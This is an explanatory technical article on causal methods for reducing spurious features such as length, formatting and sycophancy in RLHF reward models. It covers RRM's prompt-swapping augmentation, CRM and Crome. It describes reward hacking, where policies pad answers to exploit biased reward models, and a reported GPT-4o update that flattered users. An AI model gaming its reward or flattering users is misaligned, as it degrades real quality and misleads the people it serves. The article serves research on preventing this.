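# Causally Motivated Data Augmentation and Invariance Penalties for Reward Models

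## What a reward model learns from preference pairs, and how it goes wrong

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Developers of language models train one on many judgements, by people or other AI systems, about which of two answers is better. They then use it to choose among candidate answers or to train the language model, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) credits RLHF with much of the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

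Judges often favour answers that are long, neatly formatted or flattering, so a model trained on their choices learns to reward these properties along with whatever it learns about accuracy. A property that correlates with preference in the data but should not itself raise the reward is a spurious feature. Causally motivated data augmentation and invariance penalties both address spurious features, starting from an explicit claim about which properties of an answer should drive preference. Augmentation adds training examples that fit the claim. An invariance penalty adds a term to the training loss that penalises the model when its scores change with a feature that, under the claim, should not affect them.

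### From pairs to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$ and two answers, one labelled chosen ($y_w$) and the other rejected ($y_l$). *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses a public training mixture of about 700,000 such pairs from eight sources. The labels are noisy because annotators disagree with one another, and Lambert and colleagues put the resulting ceiling on accuracy at 60 to 70% for some older test sets.

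Most developers turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It gives every answer a score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability that answer 1 wins depend only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. Training minimises the average of

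$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all pairs. A pair costs 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2, 0.69 if the scores are level, and 2.13 if the rejected answer leads by 2. This amounts to ordinary binary classification, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. In practice the developer takes an existing language model, swaps its last layer for one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the weights until the loss stops falling.

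Liu and colleagues use a different design, the pairwise ranking model. It takes the prompt and both answers together and outputs the letter "A" or "B", and the probability it assigns to "A" is its estimate of how likely the first answer is to win. The researchers randomize the order of the answers so that position carries no information. This model can represent any preferences a Bradley-Terry model can, as well as patterns that no single score per answer allows, such as a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The drawback is that an answer has no score of its own, so picking the best of many takes many comparisons.

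### Why counting tokens pays

Neither design separates the reasons for a preference from features that merely accompany it. In a simple example from Liu and colleagues, 80% of chosen answers are the longer ones, so a model that only counts tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, is right 80% of the time. If the model gives the longer answer a fixed lead, the best size for the lead is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, which lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.50 using only length.

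The 80% figure is hypothetical. In the researchers' training data, the chosen answer is the longer one in around 60% of pairs, which by the same arithmetic lowers the loss only to 0.67. The gain is small, but a preference for length is easy to learn and the same rule applies across hundreds of thousands of pairs, whereas the signs of an accurate answer differ from prompt to prompt.

A reward model that judges quality well will still tend to put some weight on length. Using a feature lowers the loss whenever it predicts part of the label that the rest of the model misses, and because no reward model judges quality perfectly, length nearly always has something left to predict. More data of the same kind does not fix this. Wang and colleagues divide a reward model's error into a part caused by limited data or capacity, which shrinks with scale, and a part caused by imperfections in the data,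 which does not. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same choices whatever the sample size, so the comparisons may be unable to distinguish a spurious feature from a relevant one.

### Reward hacking

A slightly wrong score would do little harm if people only read it. Developers search for high scores, though, and the search turns up the errors. In best-of-N selection the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning the developer adjusts the language model, called the policy, to maximise

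$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the second term is a charge, of size $\beta$, for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If the reward model overvalues length, padding an answer is usually an easier way to a high score than improving it. Reward hacking is the result: the score goes up while real quality stalls or falls.

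*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines hacking for methods such as best-of-N. It occurs when, beyond some selection strength, the true reward falls even though the reward model's score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold-standard" reward model to stand in for human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and then optimised against the second model by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning. With both methods, the gold score peaked and then fell as optimisation continued. The pattern also appears outside this synthetic setting. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of standard best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as N grows.

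According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT released on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company wrote that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. Because OpenAI's account involves a mix of signals, it does not isolate a single spurious feature, but it fits the mechanism described in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), in which people reward agreement, the reward model learns this association, and the policy learns to exploit it.

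Newer reward models can still favor a wrong answer when the user suggests it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, four at or near the state of the art, on questions that each model could judge correctly. When the prompt included a wrong suggestion from the user, the models preferred the wrong answer in about 24% to 63% of cases.

### Causal vocabulary, with length and quality as the example

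In a hypothetical set of 100 preference pairs, careful writers produce answers that are both better and longer. The judge considers only quality and picks at random when two answers are equally good.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Longer answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The longer answer is better | 70 | 70 |
| The shorter answer is better | 10 | 0 |
| Equal quality | 20 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 80 |

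The longer answer wins 80 times out of 100, although the judge did not consider length. A causal graph shows why. It is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Here, arrows run from effort to both length and quality, and from quality to preference, but not from length to preference. The graph for a judge who is impressed by long answers would include that last arrow, but nobody could tell the two judges apart from the bottom row alone. The published methods use more detailed graphs, which differ in important ways.

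A missing arrow in a causal graph shows up in data as conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Among the 20 pairs of equal quality, the longer answer wins exactly half the time, so length doesn't help predict preference once quality is fixed. If the judge favored length, the longer answer would win more than 10 of the 20. Running this check on real data would require a good measure of quality, which is what the reward model was supposed to supply.

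An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of letting its usual causes determine it. Suppose an editor pads every answer to 400 words. Effort no longer determines length, so the arrow from effort to length disappears, and padded answers win no more often than before under the quality-minded judge. Reinforcement learning against a length-biased reward model has much the same effect. It makes answers longer without more effort behind them, so the 80% regularity, which held for answers that people wrote in the ordinary way, stops holding.

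Fein and colleagues ran such an intervention on GSM8K problems. For each problem they collected a wrong answer (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words), then had a language model lengthen the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A model without length bias should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often in both versions. An older reward model, built on DeBERTa, was at chance with the original answers but usually picked the correct answer once it was lengthened. Several newer models instead gave correct answers lower scores when they were longer, apparently because their developers had filtered the training data against length. A test that checked only for a preference for long answers would miss this reversed bias.

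A counterfactual version of a particular answer is the answer that would have been observed if its length had been different and everything that does not depend on length had stayed the same. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to length if it gives all these versions the same reward. Wang and colleagues write this as $r(T(z)) = r(T(z'))$ for all $z$ and $z'$, where $T(z)$ is the prompt and answer as they would have been with the spurious feature, here length, set to $z$.

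The definition is hard to apply. Wang and colleagues note that, given a 100-word answer, it is very hard to produce a 50-word answer that differs only in length. Halving the words usually removes facts or reasoning steps, which changes the quality too. Even the rewritten GSM8K answers differ from the originals in information density as well as length. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on the prompt and on who is asking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, which defines the "true" causal relationship as what the user believes to be true. Preference pairs alone cannot confirm a proposed causal graph for preferences.

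### Two families of remedy

One family of methods changes the training pairs and leaves the loss function almost unchanged. In the example, a developer would add pairs whose answers match in length but differ in quality, and pairs whose answers differ in length but match in quality, labeling these ties with a target probability of 0.5. Counting tokens then no longer helps the model predict which answer is preferred. Finding such answers is the hard part. Liu and colleagues have a simple way to get them, which is to pair prompts with answers written for other prompts, while other researchers have a language model rewrite an answer so that one attribute changes.

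The other family keeps the pairs and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,\Omega$$

Here $\Omega$ grows when the rewards vary with the spurious feature, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy on the preference pairs the developer will give up to reduce $\Omega$. Wang and colleagues sort answers into groups, by length for instance, and penalise differences between the groups' reward distributions. This needs no rewritten answers, but the developer has to name the feature and measure it. The penalty also enforces a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance.

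Correcting for one named feature at a time can also make other behaviors worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens in each answer. As they raised the penalty from zero to its highest setting, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Runs without the penalty did not show these changes in confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused them. They applied the penalty during policy training, not in the reward model's own loss, but a similar effect is plausible there because spurious features correlate with one another, and penalizing one can push the model toward another.

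### How researchers measure success

The most common benchmark for these methods is RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues. Each item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and the reward model is correct if it gives the chosen answer the higher reward. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The four main categories contain 2,985 pairs in total.

| Category | Pairs | What the reward model must tell apart |
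|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Good from clearly weaker answers to open-ended requests |
| Chat-Hard | 456 | Answers of similar quality, and polished answers that miss what the prompt asked |
| Safety | 740 | Refusals from harmful answers, and helpful replies from needless refusals |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics from versions with errors |

Chat-Hard matters most here because the more polished answer is often the wrong one. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model as their baseline, and it scored 97.77% on Chat but 51.54% on Chat-Hard, barely better than guessing. Their overall score is the plain average of the four categories. The original benchmark also includes a fifth category of older test sets at half weight, so overall scores from different papers are not always comparable.

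*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) updates RewardBench by replacing pairs, for most of the test, with sets of four answers, only one of them right. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it. Both versions are limited because they test reward models on answers fixed in advance, whereas a policy writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, in general, no score computed on fixed answers can distinguish a remedy that removed a bias from one that moved it elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true reward.

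AlpacaEval compares a language model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model. The judge tends to prefer longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), one GPT-4 model had a win rate of 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed. The paper corrects for this by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate if both models had written answers of equal length. With this correction, the same prompts changed the win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where human users vote between models, rose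 from 0.94 to 0.98.

The length-controlled win rate is a causal estimate, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that its regression assumes every model gives both long and short answers, which AlpacaEval does not check. The estimate is least reliable for a model whose answers are all about equally long. It also does not correct for formatting or tone.

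Best-of-N can also be used to test a reward model. The researcher holds the language model fixed, lets the reward model pick from N answers, and grades the picks, which allows two reward models to be compared without a full training run. When Liu and colleagues did this with their ordinary reward model and N = 64, the picks averaged 2,992 characters and won 57.62% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, or 40.52% after controlling for length.

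## Three causal diagrams of what should drive preference

Preference pairs alone cannot confirm a causal graph, so a causal method has to assume one. The robust reward model (RRM) of Liu and colleagues, the causal reward model (CRM) of Wang and colleagues and a method called Crome start from different graphs, and each graph determines which properties of an answer the method treats as spurious. The same letters also have different meanings across papers. In RRM, $A$ is an artifact and $C$ is the preference label, while in Crome $A$ is the answer and $C(A)$ its causal attributes.

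### RRM: what the prompt changes and what it does not

RRM's graph has six variables. The prompt $X$ and the two answers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are texts. The label $C$ is 1 if the judge prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise. The other two variables are unobserved numbers that lie between the texts and the label.

The contextual signal $S$ measures how much better one answer meets the need of the prompt than the other. Arrows run into it from the prompt and from both answers. The artifact $A$ sums up what a reader could notice without seeing the prompt, such as a difference in length, bold type, bullet points or a stock opening like "Sure, here is the response:". Arrows run into it from the two answers only. Liu and colleagues assume that these two numbers capture everything in the texts that bears on the label:

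$$P(C \mid X, Y_1, Y_2) = P(C \mid S, A)$$

An arrow runs from $S$ to $C$. It is an open question whether another runs from $A$ to $C$. Hypothesis $\mathcal{H}_0$ is that there is no such arrow, and hypothesis $\mathcal{H}_1$ is that there is one.

$\mathcal{H}_0$ serves in the argument both as a description of the judges, who are assumed to have ignored length and formatting, and as a goal for the reward model, which should ignore them. If the judges did favour long answers, $\mathcal{H}_0$ is false as a description, but a developer may still want a model that behaves as though it were true.

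### Why the data cannot always settle the arrow

Proposition 3.1 in Liu and colleagues' paper states that ordinary reward-model training cannot always distinguish the two hypotheses. The proof constructs one case in which it cannot. Let the judge's choice follow

$$P(C=1 \mid X, Y_1, Y_2) = \sigma(\beta_s S + \beta_a A + \alpha + \epsilon_c)$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_a$ are the weights on signal and artifact, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\epsilon_c$ is random error unrelated to $S$ and $A$. Setting $\beta_a = 0$ gives $\mathcal{H}_0$, and setting $\beta_a = 1$ gives a case of $\mathcal{H}_1$. Now suppose that $S$ and $A$ are perfectly correlated, so that $A = \beta_{as} S + \alpha_a$ for some positive $\beta_{as}$. Under $\mathcal{H}_0$ the expression inside $\sigma$, leaving out the error, is $\beta_s S + \alpha$. Adding and subtracting $\beta_{as}S$ turns it into

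$$\beta_s S + \alpha = (\beta_s - \beta_{as})\,S + A + (\alpha - \alpha_a)$$

The right-hand side puts a weight of 1 on the artifact, but both sides give the same probability for every pair, so more data of this kind cannot distinguish them.

As a made-up example, let $\beta_s = 3$, $\alpha = 0$ and $A = 2S + 1$. The table shows three judges who agree on all such data, and how each would respond if an editor padded the first answer, raising $A$ from 2 to 4 without changing $S$.

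| Judge | Expression inside $\sigma$ | Chance of choosing answer 1 ($S=0.5$, $A=2$) | Same, after padding ($S=0.5$, $A=4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers quality only | $3S$ | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Considers both | $S + A - 1$ | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Considers the artifact only | $1.5A - 1.5$ | 0.82 | 0.99 |

A reward model fitted to the original data could match any of the three. The differences appear only when something breaks the link between $S$ and $A$, and a language model trained to maximise the reward is likely to break it.

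Perfect correlation is an extreme case. With any weaker correlation, a large enough dataset would separate the two weights if researchers could measure both $S$ and $A$, but the estimates get noisier as the correlation grows. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.9 multiplies the variance of the estimated weights by about 5, and a correlation of 0.99 by about 50.

The larger obstacle is that nobody measures $S$, so the reward model has to infer it from texts and labels. Since $S$ may be any function of the prompt and both answers, a model can include the answers' length in $S$. Whatever the judges did, one can define $S$ as the log-odds of their choices and conclude that $A$ has no effect. The arrow from $A$ to $C$ therefore has a definite meaning only if $S$ is restricted to what Liu and colleagues describe in words, the degree to which an answer meets the need of this prompt.

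In the proof, the artifact $A$ is $a(X, Y_1, Y_2)$ plus noise, although the graph has no arrow from $X$ to $A$. If $A$ depends only on the answers and still tracks $S$ perfectly, then $S$ cannot change when the prompt changes and the answers stay the same. Ordinary preference data rarely contradict this, because a given pair of answers normally appears with only one prompt. Pairing the same two answers with a different prompt changes $S$ but not $A$, which breaks the correlation. RRM's data recipe is based on this swap.

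*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) treats the same obstacle as a failure of identifiability, meaning that several sets of hidden variables fit the same observations. The paper gives identifiability results for the non-spurious variables, both with and without a measured stand-in for the spurious ones. These results hold only under the paper's assumptions about how the data arose, so the developer still has to supply something that the preference labels do not contain.

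### Reading independence off the arrows

Liu and colleagues derive two conditions from their graph using d-separation, a rule for finding which independences a graph implies. Applying the rule means checking whether each path between two variables is open or blocked, where a path can follow arrows in either direction.

On the path $X \to S \to C$, the prompt affects the label through the signal. Fixing $S$ blocks this path because, once the signal is known, the prompt gives no further information about the label. Fixing effort likewise blocks the path length $\leftarrow$ effort $\rightarrow$ quality from the earlier example of careful writers. By contrast, a path through a collider, a variable that two of the path's arrows point into, is blocked until someone fixes the collider or one of its effects. Suppose a curator keeps only answers that are long or accurate, so that being kept is a collider.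 Length and accuracy may be unrelated among all answers, but they are correlated among the kept ones, because every short answer that was kept must be accurate.

Two variables are d-separated by a set of other variables if every path between them is blocked when we condition on that set. They are then conditionally independent given that set in any data the graph could generate. Liu and colleagues also assume the converse, called faithfulness, which is that conditional independence in the data implies d-separation in the graph.

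Under $\mathcal{H}_0$, every path from $A$ to $C$ leaves $A$ through one of the answers and reaches $C$ through $S$, as in $A \leftarrow Y_1 \to S \to C$. This gives two ways to block all of them:

$$\textbf{R1: } A \perp C \mid (Y_1, Y_2) \qquad\qquad \textbf{R2: } A \perp C \mid S$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". R1 fixes both answers, which blocks each path where it leaves $A$. R2 fixes the signal, which blocks each path just before it reaches $C$. $\mathcal{H}_1$ adds the direct path $A \to C$, which has no variable in the middle to fix, so by faithfulness both conditions should fail. If that were right, either condition would test for the disputed arrow.

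R1 does not work as a test, because it holds whether a judge ignores length or considers nothing else. Let $A$ be the difference in length between two answers, one of 300 words and one of 120. Holding both texts fixed also fixes $A$ at 180, and a quantity that cannot vary is independent of everything. The same problem arises for any artifact that is a fixed function of the two answers, which includes every example Liu and colleagues list.

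The faithfulness step breaks down because faithfulness generally fails when one variable is a fixed function of others. It also fails in the proof of Proposition 3.1, where $A$ determines $S$, so $S$ is independent of $C$ given $A$ despite the arrow between $S$ and $C$.

The noise term in that proof would give R1 some content. One could read $A$ as a judge's impression of length, which varies between judges even for the same two texts. Under $\mathcal{H}_1$, judges with a stronger impression would then choose the longer answer more often. Checking this would require many judgements of each pair and a record of every judge's impression, which ordinary preference datasets lack.

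R2 is a real restriction as long as $S$ does not determine $A$. In the earlier example, it means that the longer answer wins about 10 of the 20 pairs of equal quality. But checking it requires $S$. Pairs in which neither answer is better would show the effect most plainly, but they are also scarce in the data Liu and colleagues trained on. Its creators deleted pairs with similar scores wherever scores were available, reasoning that such pairs are more likely to be mislabeled.

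Liu and colleagues use R1 and R2 to design new training pairs, not to test existing data. They claim in Proposition 3.2 that training on those pairs removes the arrow.

### Crome: a short list of causes and a long list of everything else

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, sort the properties of an answer by whether they determine its quality, whether or not they depend on the prompt. Their graph for Crome follows a single answer instead of a pair. The prompt, which they call the query $Q$, shapes the intent of the writer, human or machine. That intent and a set of unobserved influences $U$, such as a habit of verbosity, produce the answer $A$. The answer in turn has causal attributes $C(A)$, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious attributes $SP(A)$, such as length, formatting and politeness. Arrows run to the true reward $R^*$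 from the prompt and from the causal attributes, but not from the spurious ones:

$$R^*(Q, A) = f^*(Q, C(A)), \qquad R^* \perp SP(A) \mid Q, C(A)$$

The second statement follows from the first by d-separation. Every path from $SP(A)$ to $R^*$ enters $R^*$ through $Q$ or $C(A)$, so conditioning on both blocks them all.

The researchers assume that the causal attributes are few and the spurious ones many and mostly unknown, so their method works only with the causal ones. A language model, the oracle LLM, reads the prompt with its two answers and names the causal attributes. In one example, a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming, and the oracle's list gives accuracy a weight of 0.30, completeness 0.25, clarity 0.20, format 0.15 and conciseness 0.10. The list includes format and conciseness, although formatting and length are the paper's standard examples of spurious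 attributes. This makes sense for a user who asked for a table, and it means that whether an attribute is causal or spurious depends on the prompt.

A further assumption distinguishes causal attributes from spurious ones by their stability. If the whole process were repeated with different writers and judges, the link from the prompt and the causal attributes to the reward would stay the same, while correlations involving spurious attributes might change. This criterion works well for a quirk of one dataset or group of annotators, but less well for a taste that nearly all judges share. If people everywhere are impressed by confident prose, the link between confidence and preference will hold in every repetition, so stability alone gives no reason to call it spurious.

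Srivastava and colleagues also allow arrows between causal and spurious attributes, in either direction. A causal attribute can change a spurious one, since a clearer explanation may take more words. A spurious attribute can also change a causal one, since a numbered list may make a proof easier to follow. The independence statement holds in both cases because fixing $C(A)$ still blocks the path to $R^*$. But in the second case, adding numbering raises the true reward by making the proof clearer. A "spurious" attribute in Crome can therefore affect the reward, but only through the causal attributes. The theorem offered in support of the method, on recovering the true reward from rewritten answers, excludes arrows from causal to spurious attributes.

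### CRM: one named feature and the part of the text it leaves alone

CRM takes its definitions from earlier work on text classifiers. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) set out to formalise stress tests, in which a tester changes a detail that should not matter, such as "Mexican" to "Indian" in a restaurant review, and checks whether the predicted sentiment changes. Wang and colleagues adopted the condition for counterfactual invariance given earlier, $r(T(z)) = r(T(z'))$ for all $z$ and $z'$, where $Z$ is the feature that should not matter and $T$ is the prompt together with its answer. Veitch and colleagues allow the equality to fail in cases that have probability zero.

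The condition applies to each answer separately, so it is stricter than requiring equal averages or even equal distributions. Suppose lengthening one answer raises its reward from 0 to 1 and lengthening another lowers its reward from 1 to 0. The short and long versions have the same distribution of rewards, but the model is not invariant because each answer's reward changed. CRM's penalty compares distributions, so it would not detect this case.

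In the graph of Wang and colleagues, $Z$ might be length, $R$ is the true reward and $L$ is the human label. The text divides by its relation to $Z$ and $L$:

- $T^{Z,\perp}$ is the part that $Z$ does not influence, such as the choice of method in a solution.
- $T^{Z \wedge L}$ is the part that $Z$ influences and that also matters to the label, such as worked steps that only fit in a longer answer.
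- $T^{L,\perp}$ is the part that does not affect the label but may change with $Z$, such as filler.

The superscripts here follow Veitch and colleagues' definitions. Wang and colleagues mix them up in places, but their argument requires these definitions. Arrows run from $Z$ into the last two parts, and from the first two parts through the true reward to the label $L$. Another arrow runs directly from $Z$ to $L$ and represents the bias, in which the judge is impressed by an answer's length.

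Veitch and colleagues show that a model is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ exactly when its output depends only on $T^{Z,\perp}$, the part of the text that $Z$ does not affect, and that this part exists whenever $Z$ is discrete, as a word count is. A reward model that is strictly invariant to length must therefore ignore both the filler and the worked steps. If cutting a proof to 50 words deletes half the argument, the model must still score the two versions equally.

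Nothing is lost when the label depends on the text only through $T^{Z,\perp}$ once $Z$ is known, a case Veitch and colleagues call a purely spurious association. In other cases, they leave it to the analyst to decide whether a dependence counts as spurious. The purely spurious case is a reasonable approximation for a feature like a stock opening phrase, but often not for length.

Wang and colleagues also changed the source of the bias. Veitch and colleagues' graph has no direct arrow from $Z$ to the label. They attribute the spurious association to a common cause or to selection. For example, people who buy books may write more cheerful reviews and also give more helpful votes, or a dataset may include only films with at least 100 reviews. The careful writers in the earlier example fit neither graph well. Effort makes their answers both longer and better, so quality is in the part of the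 text that length does not influence, yet it is correlated with length. The independence condition behind CRM's penalty assumes there is no such correlation.

### What the user supplies, and which biases escape

The three graphs divide the work between user and method differently.

| | RRM | Crome | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must name | Nothing | The causal attributes, for each prompt | The spurious feature, with a measurement for every answer |
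| What counts as spurious | Whatever depends on the answers alone | Whatever is not on the causal list | The named feature |
| Good properties at risk | Those that matter for every prompt, such as safety | Those that the oracle LLM leaves out | Content that varies with the feature |
| Biases that escape | Those that depend on the prompt | Those that the oracle LLM lists as merits | Those that nobody named |

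RRM requires the least from the user, who only has to decide whether a feature depends on the prompt, not whether it reflects quality. As a result, RRM does not treat sycophancy as an artifact. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) takes a question and adds a sentence in which the user prefers a wrong answer, for example that 2 + 2 is 5. The answer "5" agrees with the user under that prompt but not under the plain question. Because agreement can't be computed from the two answers alone, it belongs to the contextual signal, which RRM is designed to preserve.

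Much of the published testing for sycophancy does not address this problem, because researchers insert a fixed phrase instead. Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen answer 80% of the time and the rejected answer 20% of the time, and in their template the user's suggestion is the correct answer. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) defines sycophancy as favouring answers that agree with or flatter the user, then plants a sycophantic phrase in part of a dataset. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), which separates causal from non-causal factors inside the reward model, likewise tests a "sycophantic-phrasing artifact". A reader can spot a stock phrase without seeing the prompt, so it is an artifact even by RRM's definition. Success on these tests is evidence about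 how a model handles such phrases, but only weak evidence about whether it sides with a mistaken user.

Length bias can also fall outside RRM's definition, because it can depend on the prompt. *Factored Causal Representation Learning* found that the baseline reward models gave longer answers markedly lower rewards in mathematical reasoning, whereas in the mixed data that Liu and colleagues used, the longer answer is more often the chosen one. If a model rewards length in conversation and penalizes it in mathematics, the two biases could largely cancel out when answers are judged without their prompts, but each would still affect rewards on its own kind of prompt.

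The opposite error is to discard a valuable quality because it does not depend on the prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, noting that a responsible system should always be safe. A reader can often recognise an unsafe answer without seeing the question, so part of safety counts as an artifact in their graph. They suggest filtering the added pairs with a separate safety model, but leave that to future work.

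In theory, Crome handles sycophancy better because it treats agreement with the user as spurious unless the oracle LLM lists it as a cause of quality. The list is the weak point, because an oracle trained on human preferences may share the biases that the method is supposed to remove, and an attribute such as completeness can reintroduce a preference for length. The researchers also used one oracle at a time both to name the attributes and to rewrite the answers, so a mistaken idea of quality could affect both steps.

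With CRM, a developer can name agreement with the user as a feature, provided that someone records the user's stated view and marks which answers endorse it. The same is true of any feature that people can define and measure, including those that depend on the prompt. But Liu and colleagues argue that developers cannot observe every artifact, let alone control for each one. Emoji, recurring phrases and habits of tone would each need a separate measurement, and a feature that nobody has thought of gets no penalty. Naming only some artifacts also risks side effects like those that Lamparth and colleagues found when they penalised length alone.

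## Pairing prompts with answers written for other prompts

RRM creates new training pairs by placing answers under prompts they were not written for, which changes the contextual signal $S$ but not the artifact $A$. An answer about wine stains keeps its length, bullet points and tone when it appears under a question about Roman history, but it no longer helps the person asking. In ordinary preference data both answers in a pair are on topic, so a reward model can learn to rely on length and formatting while largely ignoring the prompt.

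Pairing answers with an unrelated prompt can also measure a reward model's bias. If the model prefers one of two answers when both are unrelated to the prompt, that preference must come from the answers themselves. Liu and colleagues credit this idea to earlier work on calibrating language models, and RRM turns the measurement into training data.

They use the independence conditions R1 and R2 to decide what to vary. Following R1, they keep both answers fixed and change the prompt, which changes the label. An answer preferred under its own prompt only ties with the other answer under an unrelated prompt. Following R2, they keep the prompt and its matching, winning answer fixed and vary the losing answer, which changes the artifact but not the label.

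### Fifteen pairs for each prompt

The algorithm takes $N$ preference pairs, each with a prompt $x^{(i)}$, a chosen answer $y_w^{(i)}$ and a rejected answer $y_l^{(i)}$, and has four steps:

1. Shuffle a copy of the dataset and line it up with the original, so that pair $i$ gets a random partner $j$. Shuffle once more to give it a second partner $k$.
2. Collect the six answers from pairs $i$, $j$ and $k$.
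3. Form all $\binom{6}{2} = 15$ possible pairs of these answers under the prompt $x^{(i)}$.
4. Label each pair. If both answers belong to the prompt, keep the original label. If only one does, it wins. If neither does, label the pair a tie, with a target probability of 0.5.

The 15 pairs are the original, $2 \times 4 = 8$ pairs with one mismatched answer, and $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ pairs with two mismatched answers. Using the prompts of pairs $j$ and $k` as well would give 45 pairs, but Liu and colleagues keep only the 15 with pair $i$'s prompt, for simplicity. A random shuffle leaves about one pair in the whole dataset in its original position, so accidental matches are negligible.

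As a made-up example, take three preference pairs.

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt? | W1: numbered steps, 180 words | L1: a quick tip about cold water, 60 words |
| Write a Python function that checks for palindromes. | W2: working code with an explanation, 150 words | L2: a one-line function that fails on capital letters, 40 words |
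| Why did the Roman Republic become an empire? | W3: an essay on the civil wars, 220 words | L3: a paragraph on Caesar, 90 words |

Under the wine prompt, the algorithm produces these pairs:

| Pairs | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| W1–L1 | 1 | W1 wins |
| W1–W2, W1–L2, W1–W3, W1–L3 | 4 | W1 wins |
| L1–W2, L1–L2, L1–W3, L1–L3 | 4 | L1 wins |
| W2–L2, W3–L3, W2–W3, W2–L3, W3–L2, L2–L3 | 6 | Tie |

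A model that scores answers only by word count gets the original pair right. It also gets four of the eight pairs with one mismatched answer right, since W1 is longer than three of the mismatched answers and L1 is longer than only one. In the six tied pairs it scores the longer answer higher, and the loss penalises it each time.

The even split reflects a general property of the method. Across the whole dataset, each answer wins four mismatched pairs under its own prompt and loses four as a mismatched answer under other prompts. For any property $g(y)$ that can be computed from a single answer, such as its length or its number of emoji, it follows that

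$$\sum_{\text{mismatched pairs}} \big[\,g(y_{\text{winner}}) - g(y_{\text{loser}})\,\big] = 0$$

The sum is zero even for properties nobody has thought to measure, which is a major advantage over methods that correct for named features. The method also needs no new annotation or text generation, because every answer already exists in the dataset.

Labeling the pairs this way assumes that even a rejected answer is an acceptable reply to its own prompt. Liu and colleagues defend this assumption because a language model usually wrote the rejected answer in response to that prompt. The assumption is weakest for harmful requests. If the prompt asked how to make a weapon and L1 explained it, L1 would be labeled better than four harmless mismatched answers. A safe answer can also be labeled as tied with an unsafe one. Liu and colleagues suggest having another AI system check the new pairs against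 written rules on matters such as safety, style and factual accuracy.

### What the filter keeps

Most of the new pairs are too easy to teach the model much, because the mismatched answer comes from a random prompt and is usually far off topic. Liu and colleagues therefore train an ordinary reward model on the original data, use it to score a random half of the new pairs, and keep the ones where its prediction differs from the label by at least 0.2:

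$$\big|\hat{P}(A \succ B) - P^*(A \succ B)\big| \ge 0.2$$

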